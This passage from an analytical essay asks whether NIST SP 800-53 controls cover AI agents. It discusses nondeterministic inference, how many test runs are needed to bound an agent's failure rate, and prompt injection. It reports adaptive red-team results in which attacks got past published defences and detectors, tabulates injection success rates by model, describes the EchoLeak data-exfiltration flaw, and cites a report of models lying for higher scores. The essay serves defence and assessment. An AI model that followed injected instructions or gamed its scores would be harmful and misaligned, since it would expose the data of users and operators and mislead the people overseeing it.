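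dig8ital, working from much the same controls, did find a match for prompt injection. The two results differ because dig8ital accepted any control that could be stretched to fit, while Nguyen and colleagues looked for one that dealt with the threat. They blame the guide's ATLAS-based threat list, which they describe as built around older machine learning attacks. That explanation is awkward, since they also gave ATLAS the joint highest score for injection.

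We can only guess how SP 800-53 would have scored, but the scores of other frameworks offer a clue. The GAO framework, which according to Nguyen and colleagues contains no specific technical controls, scored a 2 on 79 of the 193 threats (40.9%) through requirements such as keeping records and monitoring for drift. The CDAO toolkit scored highest on non-determinism because it makes monitoring tools mandatory. If requiring monitoring is enough for a 2, SP 800-53 would probably receive many 2s, since it has whole families of controls on logging, assessment and system integrity.

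### Technology neutrality

Even if the scoring were flawless, defenders of the catalogues could reply that a framework can control a threat without naming it. Catalogues avoid naming technologies so that they don't go out of date with each new one. AC-6 (least privilege) therefore covered AI agents before companies had any.

On the scale used by Nguyen and colleagues, a general control will normally count as indirect coverage and earn a 2, so a catalogue of general controls could reach the expected average only by earning a 2 on practically every item. They also list a framework's lack of guidance on LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI, three software packages for building agents, as a gap. By that reasoning, SP 800-53 would fail to cover databases too, because it has no separate control for each brand.

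Ordinary security controls address many of the threats. Some approval systems, for example, let a request through if nobody answers in time. An attacker can have an agent submit a dangerous request on a Friday with a two-hour limit, and it will run before anyone reads it on Monday. Nguyen and colleagues recommend refusing requests that time out and requiring more than one approver. Neither remedy is specific to AI. CIO Influence reports that the study also advises giving agents the minimum authority for each task, keeping the memories of different teams separate, treating messages from other agents as untrusted, and watching for unexpected use of tools. SP 800-53 has controls for all of these.

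The reply is weaker when a control applies but rests on an assumption that is untrue of agents. An agent picks its tools partly by reading a short description of each. In one of the threats, an attacker describes a tool in a shared registry as fast because it skips validation, and agents begin to prefer it. SI-7 (integrity of software and information) guards against unauthorised changes, so it can stop an outsider who tampers with the registry. But if the description came from the tool's own supplier, who is entitled to publish there, SI-7 would find no unauthorised change and the agent would still choose the dangerous tool.

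An organisation could require an administrator to approve every tool, which is also a good technology-neutral control. But the administrator would have to know that a harmless-looking sentence in a tool's description can steer an agent, and a catalogue that names no technologies leaves its users to find that out themselves. A large bank may have staff who can do this, but a small company working through the controls one by one could easily check the tool's code and never read its description. This is a good reason to publish threat lists alongside the catalogue, even flawed ones.

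Neutral wording helps least with variation between runs. CA-8 (penetration testing) applies to an agent as much as to a payroll system, so the catalogue covers the activity. But an assessor may still not know how many times to repeat a failed attack before recording the result as "satisfied".

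## Testing a system that gives different results on each run

How often an assessor should repeat a test depends on how much an agent's results vary from run to run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for fifteen language models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and car making, where engineers want to know much more than an average success rate. If an agent completes 80% of its tasks and always fails on the same fifth, its owner can find those tasks and give them to a person. The owner can't do this for an agent that has the same success rate but fails on a different fifth each time.

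### The Princeton measurements

The Princeton group used twelve measures in four categories. Consistency covers whether an agent reaches the same result, takes the same steps and uses a similar amount of computing when it repeats a task. Robustness covers how well it copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and data in a new format. Predictability covers how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success, and safety covers how often it breaks a rule and how much harm results.

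The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and worked through two sets of tasks. GAIA tests a general assistant on jobs such as looking things up on the web and handling files, and the group used the 165 tasks in its validation split. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, with refunds, changed bookings and cancellations. The group used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The group also tried five rewordings of each task, and ran the tasks again with a 20% chance of injected faults such as tool errors.

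Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of results as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, because the measure depends only on how often the outcomes match. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and an airline agent that approves three of five identical refund requests scores 0.04.

Five runs are too few to judge an agent on a single task. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.2 and score a perfect 1 on about one task in sixteen. The group averages the measure over many tasks, which is more informative.

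Reliability rose with capability, but only a little and unevenly. Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. Every model had low or modest consistency, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so. The group suggests that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more in which one they use. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

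Other measures improved more. The newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, and they broke fewer rules. The most capable model from each provider broke the fewest. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

The overall score excludes safety because the group did not want an average to hide rare disasters. That is a good reason, but anyone who quotes only the headline finding of slow progress will miss the improvement in safety, which is the one that matters most to a security assessor.

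The study has other limits. The group used one scaffold for each set of tasks, and another language model judged whether agents had broken rules. The group tested only accidents and ordinary variation. An attacker looks for the inputs on which an agent does worst, so an agent's score in this study is a poor guide to how it would behave under attack.

### Variation at temperature zero

The agents' results varied between runs even though the Princeton group set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, which turns off the ordinary randomness. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so some of their variation may come from ordinary randomness. The variation in the other models must have another cause.

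*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how the ordinary randomness in a model's output works. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token using a pseudo-random number generator, a routine whose numbers look random but follow from a starting value called a seed. If an engineer keeps the seed and everything else the same, the draws repeat. When the temperature setting is zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one.

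The scores themselves can still change, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. mbgsec's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a set of annotated extracts from a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

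Providers process many customers' requests together in a batch to use their chips efficiently, and the batch size depends on how busy they are. A model adds up millions of numbers for each token, and the software picks the fastest order of addition for each batch size. The order can change the result. According to the passage from Thinking Machines Lab in Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), changes in the provider's load are the main reason nearly all services that run language models give varying results. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people sent requests at the same moment, although none of their text leaks into it.

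The rounding differences are tiny and usually harmless, but when two tokens have almost the same score, they can change which one ranks first. *The Non-Determinism Tax* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. The answers first differed at token 103, where 992 had "Queens, New York" and 8 had "New York City".

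One changed token usually alters nearly everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a small model one at a time, then sent them again at six a second so that the software would batch them. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first mismatch.

In an agent, the changed token may be part of a command. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a refund dispute in which the agent asks the customer a question in one run, looks up the account in another, and passes the case to a person in a third. Each choice brings back different information, which goes into the model's next input. Even with a fixed seed, a web page can change between runs or a database can time out.

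Engineers can remove the numerical variation, but doing so makes the system slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers in 1,000 runs after rewriting the relevant routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on batch size. In the extracts that mbgsec reproduces, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 seconds with the first version of the new routines and 42 seconds with an improved version, which is about 61.5% longer than normal.

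LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode, faster than an earlier version, for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In 50 trials of each test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the repeatable mode produced only one per test. The repeatable mode slowed SGLang by about 34% on average, and the developers recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

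Gond and colleagues found that a single request for repeatable output could slow down every other request in the batch, cutting total throughput from 931 tokens a second to about 415. Their method checks and corrects only the requests that need repeatability, which should make it practical for audits. But if the agent runs in repeatable mode during the assessment and in fast mode afterwards, the assessor has seen only one of the answers that customers may get.

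### Repeatable and still wrong

Suppose the shop pays to make its email agent fully repeatable. If the agent declines an assessor's emailed request for a $200 refund, it will decline that same email every time. But the next customer will write a different email, which nobody has tested.

This is the problem of learned behaviour, and it would remain even if every provider adopted the repeatable routines. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" mean the same thing, but some models did noticeably worse when the Princeton group reworded instructions in this way. Most models coped better with broken tools than with a new phrasing. A customer does not know which phrasing the assessor tested.

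An agent's input may change even when the email it receives is identical. Its text block may also contain the date, the customer's order history and the current refund policy, all of which can change overnight. Hydari and Iqbal therefore say that a run repeats only if the operator keeps all of this, and the model, unchanged.

The non-determinism that some people object to in agents is thus the more tractable problem. Repeatability is still useful because it helps people reproduce incidents and check test results. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments at temperature zero, a model's accuracy on the same test could shift by ten percentage points or more between runs. Removing that noise makes the measurement cleaner, but an assessor still has to predict how the agent will behave on emails that nobody has written yet.

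### How many clean runs are enough

An assessor can test such a system statistically, without inspecting the model's internals. If an agent fails on a share p of its runs, the chance that it completes n runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a 1% failure rate therefore has about a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without failing (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). An assessor who took 100 clean runs as proof of a failure rate below 1% would be wrong about such agents more than a third of the time.

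After n clean runs, the assessor can bound the failure rate p by finding the value at which that result would have had only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is called a 95% upper confidence bound. For large n, this is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs in a row | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that an agent with a 1% failure rate gets this far |
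|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically none |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Practically none |

The first row covers an assessor who emails one request for a $200 refund and sees the agent decline it. After that test, the agent could still fail on up to 95% of runs. If it passes five runs, the number the Princeton group used for each task, that upper limit falls to 45%.

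The last two rows correspond to reliability levels proposed to NIST. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) summarises the comments NIST received on its January request for information. According to that summary, researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of between 99.9% and 99.999%, which today's agents don't reach. It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show 99.9% reliability, and about 300,000 to show 99.999%.

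If one run fails, the assessor needs even more runs. With one failure in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so an assessor who wants to allow for one failure and still show a 99.9% success rate must plan for roughly 4,700 runs. The assessor should also fix the number of runs beforehand, because someone who keeps adding runs until the figures look good will eventually pass some bad agents.

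Other industries set even stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite a safety standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, and a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so engineers don't demonstrate the aviation figure by flying. They analyse the design, calculate how parts can fail, add backups, and use testing to check the analysis. They can analyse the software around a language model in this way, but they have no comparable analysis of the model itself, so for that they have to rely on testing.

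### Three assumptions behind the arithmetic

The bound of 3/n holds only if the runs are independent, the test inputs resemble the real ones and the model stays the same.

Assessors can easily overestimate how independent their test runs are. Sending the same email 3,000 times shows a lot about how a system handles that email, but little about how it handles others. The Princeton study ran each of 165 GAIA tasks five times, for a total of 825 runs, but for a fully repeatable agent the last four runs of each task would add no information. If such an agent passed all 165 tasks, the bound on its failure rate would be 1.8%. Passing all 26 airline tasks would give a bound of 11%. The more repeatable an agent is, the less an assessor learns from repeating runs, so the assessor needs new inputs instead.

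New inputs help only if they resemble the inputs the agent will receive. For a shop, a random sample of last year's emails is probably the best available source. But the sample won't include complaints about a product that goes on sale next month, or emails from an attacker, who can keep trying different wordings until one works.

The bound also counts every failure equally. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agents' failures as "heavy-tailed", meaning that most do little harm but a few are catastrophic. An agent that misspells a name in an email once in a hundred runs has the same failure rate as one that deletes a database equally often. The assessor therefore needs a separate bound for serious failures. Because these failures are rare, tests for them are the most likely to come back clean, and a clean result is the least informative.

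Someone also has to decide whether each run was a failure. People can read 300 transcripts but hardly 300,000. The Princeton group used a language model as the judge and admits that this introduces its own reliability problems. If the judge misses half of all failures, the true bound is twice the calculated one. If it wrongly flags one good run in a thousand, a test of 300,000 runs produces about 300 false alarms for people to check.

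Ordinary software can score the test runs when the right answer is known in advance or the rule is simple, such as a $50 limit on refunds. But software that can detect a refund above the limit in a test can usually block it in live use too, as the shop's payment system did, and then the shop no longer needs thousands of runs to show that the agent respects the limit. Statistical testing is most necessary for failures that are hard to score automatically, such as a misleading reply to a customer.

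### Model updates and change control

The assessor often cannot control whether the assumption of an unchanged model holds. Suppose the shop completes 3,000 clean runs in March, and in April its provider replaces the model but keeps the same model name. The March runs tested the old model. The new model that now answers the shop's emails may be better, but the shop has no test results for it.

In SP 800-53, CM-2 (baseline configuration) requires an organisation to keep a current record of how its system is set up. CM-3 (configuration change control) requires it to decide which kinds of change need control, and to review and approve those changes before anyone makes them. Both controls work when the organisation makes the changes itself or hears of them. With a silent update, nobody in the organisation proposes a change, so no review begins and the record goes out of date unnoticed.

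Defenders of the catalogues can point out that unrequested updates are an old problem. Companies that rent accounting software online get them too, and handle them with contracts that require notice. Pinning the model to a fixed version, as dig8ital recommends, serves the same purpose. The shop should pin the version and also require notice in its contract.

A model's responses can change even when its version is pinned. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, or the number or type of processors, can alter them significantly. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of reasoning. A provider could switch to new processors and truthfully say that the version is the same. A customer's record under CM-2 would not normally include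 the provider's processors.

The shop can also change how the agent acts by editing its standing instructions, connecting a new tool or uploading a revised refund policy. According to Hydari and Iqbal, an operator who wants to replay an agent's run has to preserve the assembled text, the retrieved documents, the agent's memory, the list of tools and the policies. Those items would also be a good starting point for the agent's baseline under CM-2. Many companies probably treat edits to a prompt as ordinary office work and never send them through change control.

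After a system changes, the assessor must decide how much to retest. When a developer patches a payroll program, a reviewer can read the altered lines and focus testing on the functions that use them. A retrained model comes with no list of altered behaviours, so in principle all the earlier test evidence is in doubt. If a provider updated its model every month, a customer with a reliability target of 99.999% would need 300,000 new test runs without a failure each month.

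Detecting a silent update can also take many test runs. If the model were repeatable, the shop could send it the same prompts every night, and any difference in the answers would reveal a change, but not whether the agent had become worse. With a model whose answers vary anyway, the shop has to compare failure rates. It would need about 1,800 runs before the change and another 1,800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals in any case, because databases, web pages and tools change even when the model does not.

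### Biometrics, malware scanners and staff

The best defence of the catalogues is that organisations already rely on safeguards that sometimes fail. NIST's catalogue includes biometrics even though it describes them as probabilistic. Malware scanners miss some malicious files, and clerks make mistakes. Employers don't test a new clerk with 3,000 emails, so it seems unfair to reject an AI agent because testers cannot prove that its failure rate is as low as 0.1%.

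The reply is right that a safeguard doesn't have to be perfect or repeatable, but its claim that agents already fit the same scheme is weaker.

Biometrics offer the most favourable example of how a system with variable results can be tested. Engineers measure a fingerprint reader's two types of error separately, using the false-match rate for accepting the wrong finger and the false-non-match rate for rejecting the right one. They can test for false matches with relatively few people, because one print from each of 1,000 people yields 499,500 pairs of prints from different people. The pairs are not fully independent, but they still provide far more evidence than 1,000 separate trials. Everyone agrees on what a false match is, so a buyer can specify a maximum rate and a laboratory can check it.

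For an agent, people would first have to agree on what counts as a failure. An agent might give the right refund but take twice as long, or ask a question that a good clerk wouldn't have needed to ask, and whether either is a failure depends on the job. Measurement methods are also unsettled. Almost half of τ-bench's airline tasks contained errors, and readers of an early version of the Princeton paper found a mistake in the calculation of consistency, which the group then corrected. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that decisions about which agent to deploy can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty or the judge.

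Malware detection is a closer comparison, and it better supports the case for existing catalogues. Attackers write new malware specifically to get past scanners, so a scanner's score on old files is weak evidence of how well it will work next month. SP 800-53 still includes malicious code protection as SI-3, and sensible organisations use it as one layer among several. An agent's trained refusal to follow harmful instructions could be used in the same way. But when a scanner misses a file, the malware does the harm, whereas an agent that fails to refuse may do the harm itself, for example by transferring money.

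Defenders of existing catalogues most often compare agents to staff, and the supervision and approvals that catch clerks' mistakes can apply to agents too. But the scale is different. A clerk who mishandles 1% of emails and answers 50 a day makes a mistake every other day on average, and a colleague may well catch it. An agent with the same failure rate that answers 10,000 a day makes about 100 mistakes a day, possibly all of the same kind. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks can be a useful assistant to a person who checks its work, but they consider the same agent unacceptable if it works alone and fails unpredictably.

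Agents lack an agreed error rate to measure, a test set that represents the job and a threshold to pass. The Princeton group suggests that companies set minimum scores before they let an agent out of a trial, but doesn't say what the scores should be. An agent at the lower end of the range in the Princeton filing fails a hundred times as often as one at the upper end. SP 800-53 could quite easily include a threshold as another blank for the organisation to fill in, like those in AC-6 (least privilege), but the number would mean little until assessors had a common way of measuring it.

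Until then, a company can reduce the reliability it needs to prove. Suppose the shop's payment system allows one refund per order and none above $50. If the agent wrongly grants a refund on 1% of 10,000 orders, the shop loses at most about $5,000, which it can weigh against the cost of having staff do the work. To support that 1% figure, the shop needs about 300 runs without a wrong refund on a representative sample of emails, few enough for a person to read every one. Without the cap, a single wrong refund could cost more than all the others combined, so the shop could infer very little about its likely losses from a 1% failure rate.

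## Prompt injection and the input validation control

A sample of last year's emails can show how often the shop's agent makes mistakes, but not how often it will obey an email written to manipulate it. dig8ital likened this attack, prompt injection, to SQL injection, and assigned it first to SI-10 (input validation) and then to SI-3 (malicious code protection). Web developers have a complete fix for SQL injection, so if prompt injection is the same flaw in a new setting, SI-10 is enough to address it.

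SI-10 requires an organisation to check that inputs are valid, and lets the organisation specify which inputs. In its discussion of the control, NIST suggests checking properties such as character set, length, numerical range and acceptable values. An enhancement, SI-10(6), requires organisations to prevent injections of untrusted data, and NIST names parameterised interfaces as one way to do it.

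### What a parameterised query does

Suppose staff at the shop look up orders by typing a surname into a web page. A careless developer builds the database command by pasting the surname into it:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'
```

The database uses the quotation marks to find where the name starts and ends. A customer called O'Brien breaks this command, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and parses "Brien" as SQL. An attacker who supplies the name can end it early in the same way and write the rest of the command to read or change the whole database.

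The developer could reject apostrophes, which would lock out O'Brien and probably miss some other trick. A parameterised query is better:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?
```

The application sends this command with a placeholder where the name should go. The database interprets the command before it receives the name as a separate value, so it can only compare that value with the surnames in the table. A search for O'Brien returns O'Brien's order, and an attacker's text matches no surname.

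This fix doesn't depend on guessing what attackers will type. An assessor can verify it by checking the code for commands that the application still builds by pasting in input. SI-10(6) therefore passes all three tests for SQL injection: the catalogue includes it, its working assumption is true, and someone can show that it works.

### Why a model has no placeholder

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two misleads experienced web developers. A SQL database engine carries out instructions and stores data or uses it in queries, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, regardless of who wrote the earlier ones. He concludes that because the model has no inherent separation between instructions and data,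 prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

The labels that developers put on the parts of the text don't supply that separation. Perplexity, an AI search company that runs agents for millions of users, made this point to NIST in March 2026. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the boundary that labels create "a learned convention rather than a hard security guarantee". It adds that a text's tone and structure often influence a model more than the text's official rank does, though newer models follow rank more reliably.

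Some researchers attach the label to each token's numerical representation instead of writing it into the text. That should make labels harder to forge, because an attacker controls only the text. But the model still has to learn how to respond to the label, so nobody can confirm by inspection that it will always respond correctly.

SI-10 faces a more basic difficulty because the shop wants its agent to follow some of the instructions in an email. A customer who writes "Please cancel my order" is an outsider giving the agent an instruction it is supposed to obey. Software can check a surname against a definition, but a valid email to a shop is anything a customer might reasonably write, and a planted instruction can look just like that. Blocking known phrases fails for the same reason, and David C warns against it because attackers can reword a request in endless ways.

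SI-10 would work if the shop replaced free text with a form that accepted only an order number and one of five reasons for a return, but the shop would then no longer need a language model.

David C's argument shows that input validation can't guarantee protection against prompt injection, but none of this shows that attacks succeed often. Defenders of the catalogues can answer that malware scanners offer no guarantee either, so it is more useful to compare how often attacks get past each control.

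### Tests with attackers who adapt

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports an early experiment by CAISI, the NIST centre that later issued the request for information on agents. CAISI tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024 that had resisted known attacks better than most models. For the experiment, CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test from ETH Zurich in which an agent does routine office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while some of the material it reads contains planted instructions.

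The strongest attack already in the test succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from the centre and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they weren't designed for.

The model is long out of date, so the 81% is no guide to an agent a company might buy now. The jump from 11% still matters because the agent was the same in both measurements, so an assessor who ran only the published attacks would have understated the danger by a factor of seven.

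*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (a user's own attempts to get round a model's rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks for each defence, and most success rates rose above 90%.

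Several of these defences are what a company might buy to satisfy SI-10 or SI-3. One marks trusted text and another repeats the user's request, both to keep the model to that request. The standard attacks in AgentDojo beat them as little as 1% of the time, and the new ones more than 95% of the time. Training a model on past attacks did no better. Against one such model, the success rate rose from 2% with the standard attacks to 96% with the new ones. The new attacks also got past separate detectors, which work rather like malware scanners, more than 90% of the time for three of the four and 71% of the time for the fourth. A detector sits outside the model, as ordinary software does, but it is itself a trained model, and attackers can fool it in the same way.

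Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that few real attackers would have, including plenty of computing power and, for the detectors, the confidence score that each attempt received. They still recommend detectors as one layer of defence because detectors stop unsophisticated attacks. Organisations expect roughly the same of SI-3 for malware, so SI-3, dig8ital's second choice of control, was better than its first.

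Detectors also raise false alarms, which the success rates don't measure. Li and colleagues warn that when nearly all inputs are harmless, nearly all alarms will be false. If the shop gets 10,000 emails in a day, one of them hostile, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, staff will have to read about 100 emails to find one attack. SI-3 requires organisations to address false positives, so NIST anticipated the problem, but the control doesn't reduce it.

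### Success rates in 2026

Models have become much more resistant to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so these rates probably overstate what an outsider would achieve with the same number of tries.

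Since an attacker can usually try again, the more useful figure is the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July figures for a Gray Swan benchmark with 15 attempts per scenario. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 15 attempts on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the newest figures, which come from Gray Swan's tracker.

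| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

Success rates depend on the attacks as well as the model, so they aren't comparable across sources. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, appears twice with different results. The difference is even clearer for Claude Opus 4.5. In the competition, 0.5% of all attempts on it succeeded, compared with 2.5% of a set of attacks that had already beaten at least one model. On another Gray Swan benchmark, which uses stronger attacks, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus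 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

Even so, the best models of 2026 clearly resist prompt injection better than those of 2025, and critics of the catalogues should acknowledge this. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 2.3%, and this bound applies only to attacks like those tested.

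The range is a problem for anyone relying on SI-10. The control has a parameter for which inputs to check, but none for how often the check may fail. Two companies could therefore describe input validation identically in their security plans, even if prompt injection almost always fails against one company's model and almost always succeeds against the other's.

Buyers can't always find out how much an attack's success rate rises with repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for recent models from four companies and found that only Anthropic showed this. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, though its card for GPT-6 Astra reports results for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI's own benchmark for indirect attacks gives Astra a defence rate of 99.79% per query, which sounds much safer than an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts.

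### How attempts add up

If each prompt injection attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a success rate of 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Readers can check the formula against published results. CAISI tried five harmful tasks 25 times each on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder gives results at 10 and 100 attempts for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat gives them at 200 attempts for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Schneier on Security quotes the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

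| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate of repeated attacks in every case because the attempts aren't independent. The one-attempt figure is an average over scenarios, some of which are far easier to attack than others. If attacks succeeded 47% of the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, the average would be 4.7%, the same as for Opus 4.5. After ten attempts, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in the weak scenario and nowhere else, so the measured rate would be about 10%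 and would stay there however many more attempts were made.

The wording of an attack matters in the same way. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, which had been hard to beat in the competition. By comparison, only 0.5% of all attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded.

VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, although attacks often succeeded against the same model in the graphical one. The shop's agent may likewise withstand hundreds of attempts or fail on the second or third, and the owner can't tell which from a published average.

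The formula can also underestimate attackers' success, because it assumes that they don't learn. In the competition, successes against several models came faster after the first few thousand attempts, possibly because participants reused an approach that had worked. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one system and use it on another, where the first attempt that anyone sees may succeed.

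AC-7 in SP 800-53 counters repeated guessing by limiting failed logins, which works because a wrong password is easy to detect. A failed prompt injection may look like an ordinary email that the agent answered normally, so there is often no visible failure to count. David C suggests recording failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and may cause such failures as they do. This is good advice and already existing practice under the logging and monitoring controls, but it won't catch an attacker who refined the attack elsewhere.

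CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which summarises the same data, calls security evaluation for AI "a continuously moving target". An assessor who wants evidence under CA-8 (penetration testing) therefore needs people to attack the particular agent, and to do so again after new attacks appear, whereas for SQL injection it is enough to read the code once per change.

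### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what can happen when the check on incoming text fails in a real product. Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's mail and files. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak as a case in which indirect injection could take data out of the company without the user doing anything. Security researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft in 2025. Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been affected.

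Such an attack works only if the screening of incoming text lets the hostile part through. dig8ital assigns that screening to SI-10 or SI-3, so in control terms, input validation failed. The loss would have come only later, when company data went to an address the attacker controlled.

Other controls apply at that point. Under AC-4 (information flow), the company could forbid the assistant to send data from internal files to an outside address when it has also been reading outside mail. Under SC-7 (boundary protection), it could block all outgoing connections except those to listed destinations. Neither rule depends on recognising a hostile email, but the list must exclude sites that pass data on, because an attacker will look for one. AC-6 (least privilege) could have reduced the amount of data at risk by limiting which files the assistant could search, although companies buy Copilot largely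 to search their files.

### Old controls around a model that anyone can fool

The best defence of the catalogues, which EchoLeak suggests, is that dig8ital merely chose the wrong control. Defenders can accept everything David C says about input validation and still point out that SP 800-53 has other controls, which limit what a deceived program can do and work even if nobody can prevent the deception. David C largely agrees. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an attacker can always try to misuse its authority, and tells designers to rely on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do.

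He also passes on a rule, from an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. In the shop, an agent reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what the stranger may do.

Four controls can put that rule into practice. AC-6 gives the agent access only to the orders of the customer who wrote, and only for the length of this job. AC-3 (access enforcement) makes the payment system reject a refund above $50 or a second refund on the same order. AC-4 stops one customer's details from entering a message to another. Least privilege alone could not do this if the agent had standing access to both customers' details. SC-7 lets the agent send mail only to the address on the order.

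An attacker who took over the model completely could get at most a $50 refund on their own order and a strange email addressed to them, harm the shop could survive.

Assurance also becomes easier because, as with the refund cap, the assessor can bypass the model and send each forbidden request from the agent's account, such as a request for another customer's order or a request to message an unknown address.

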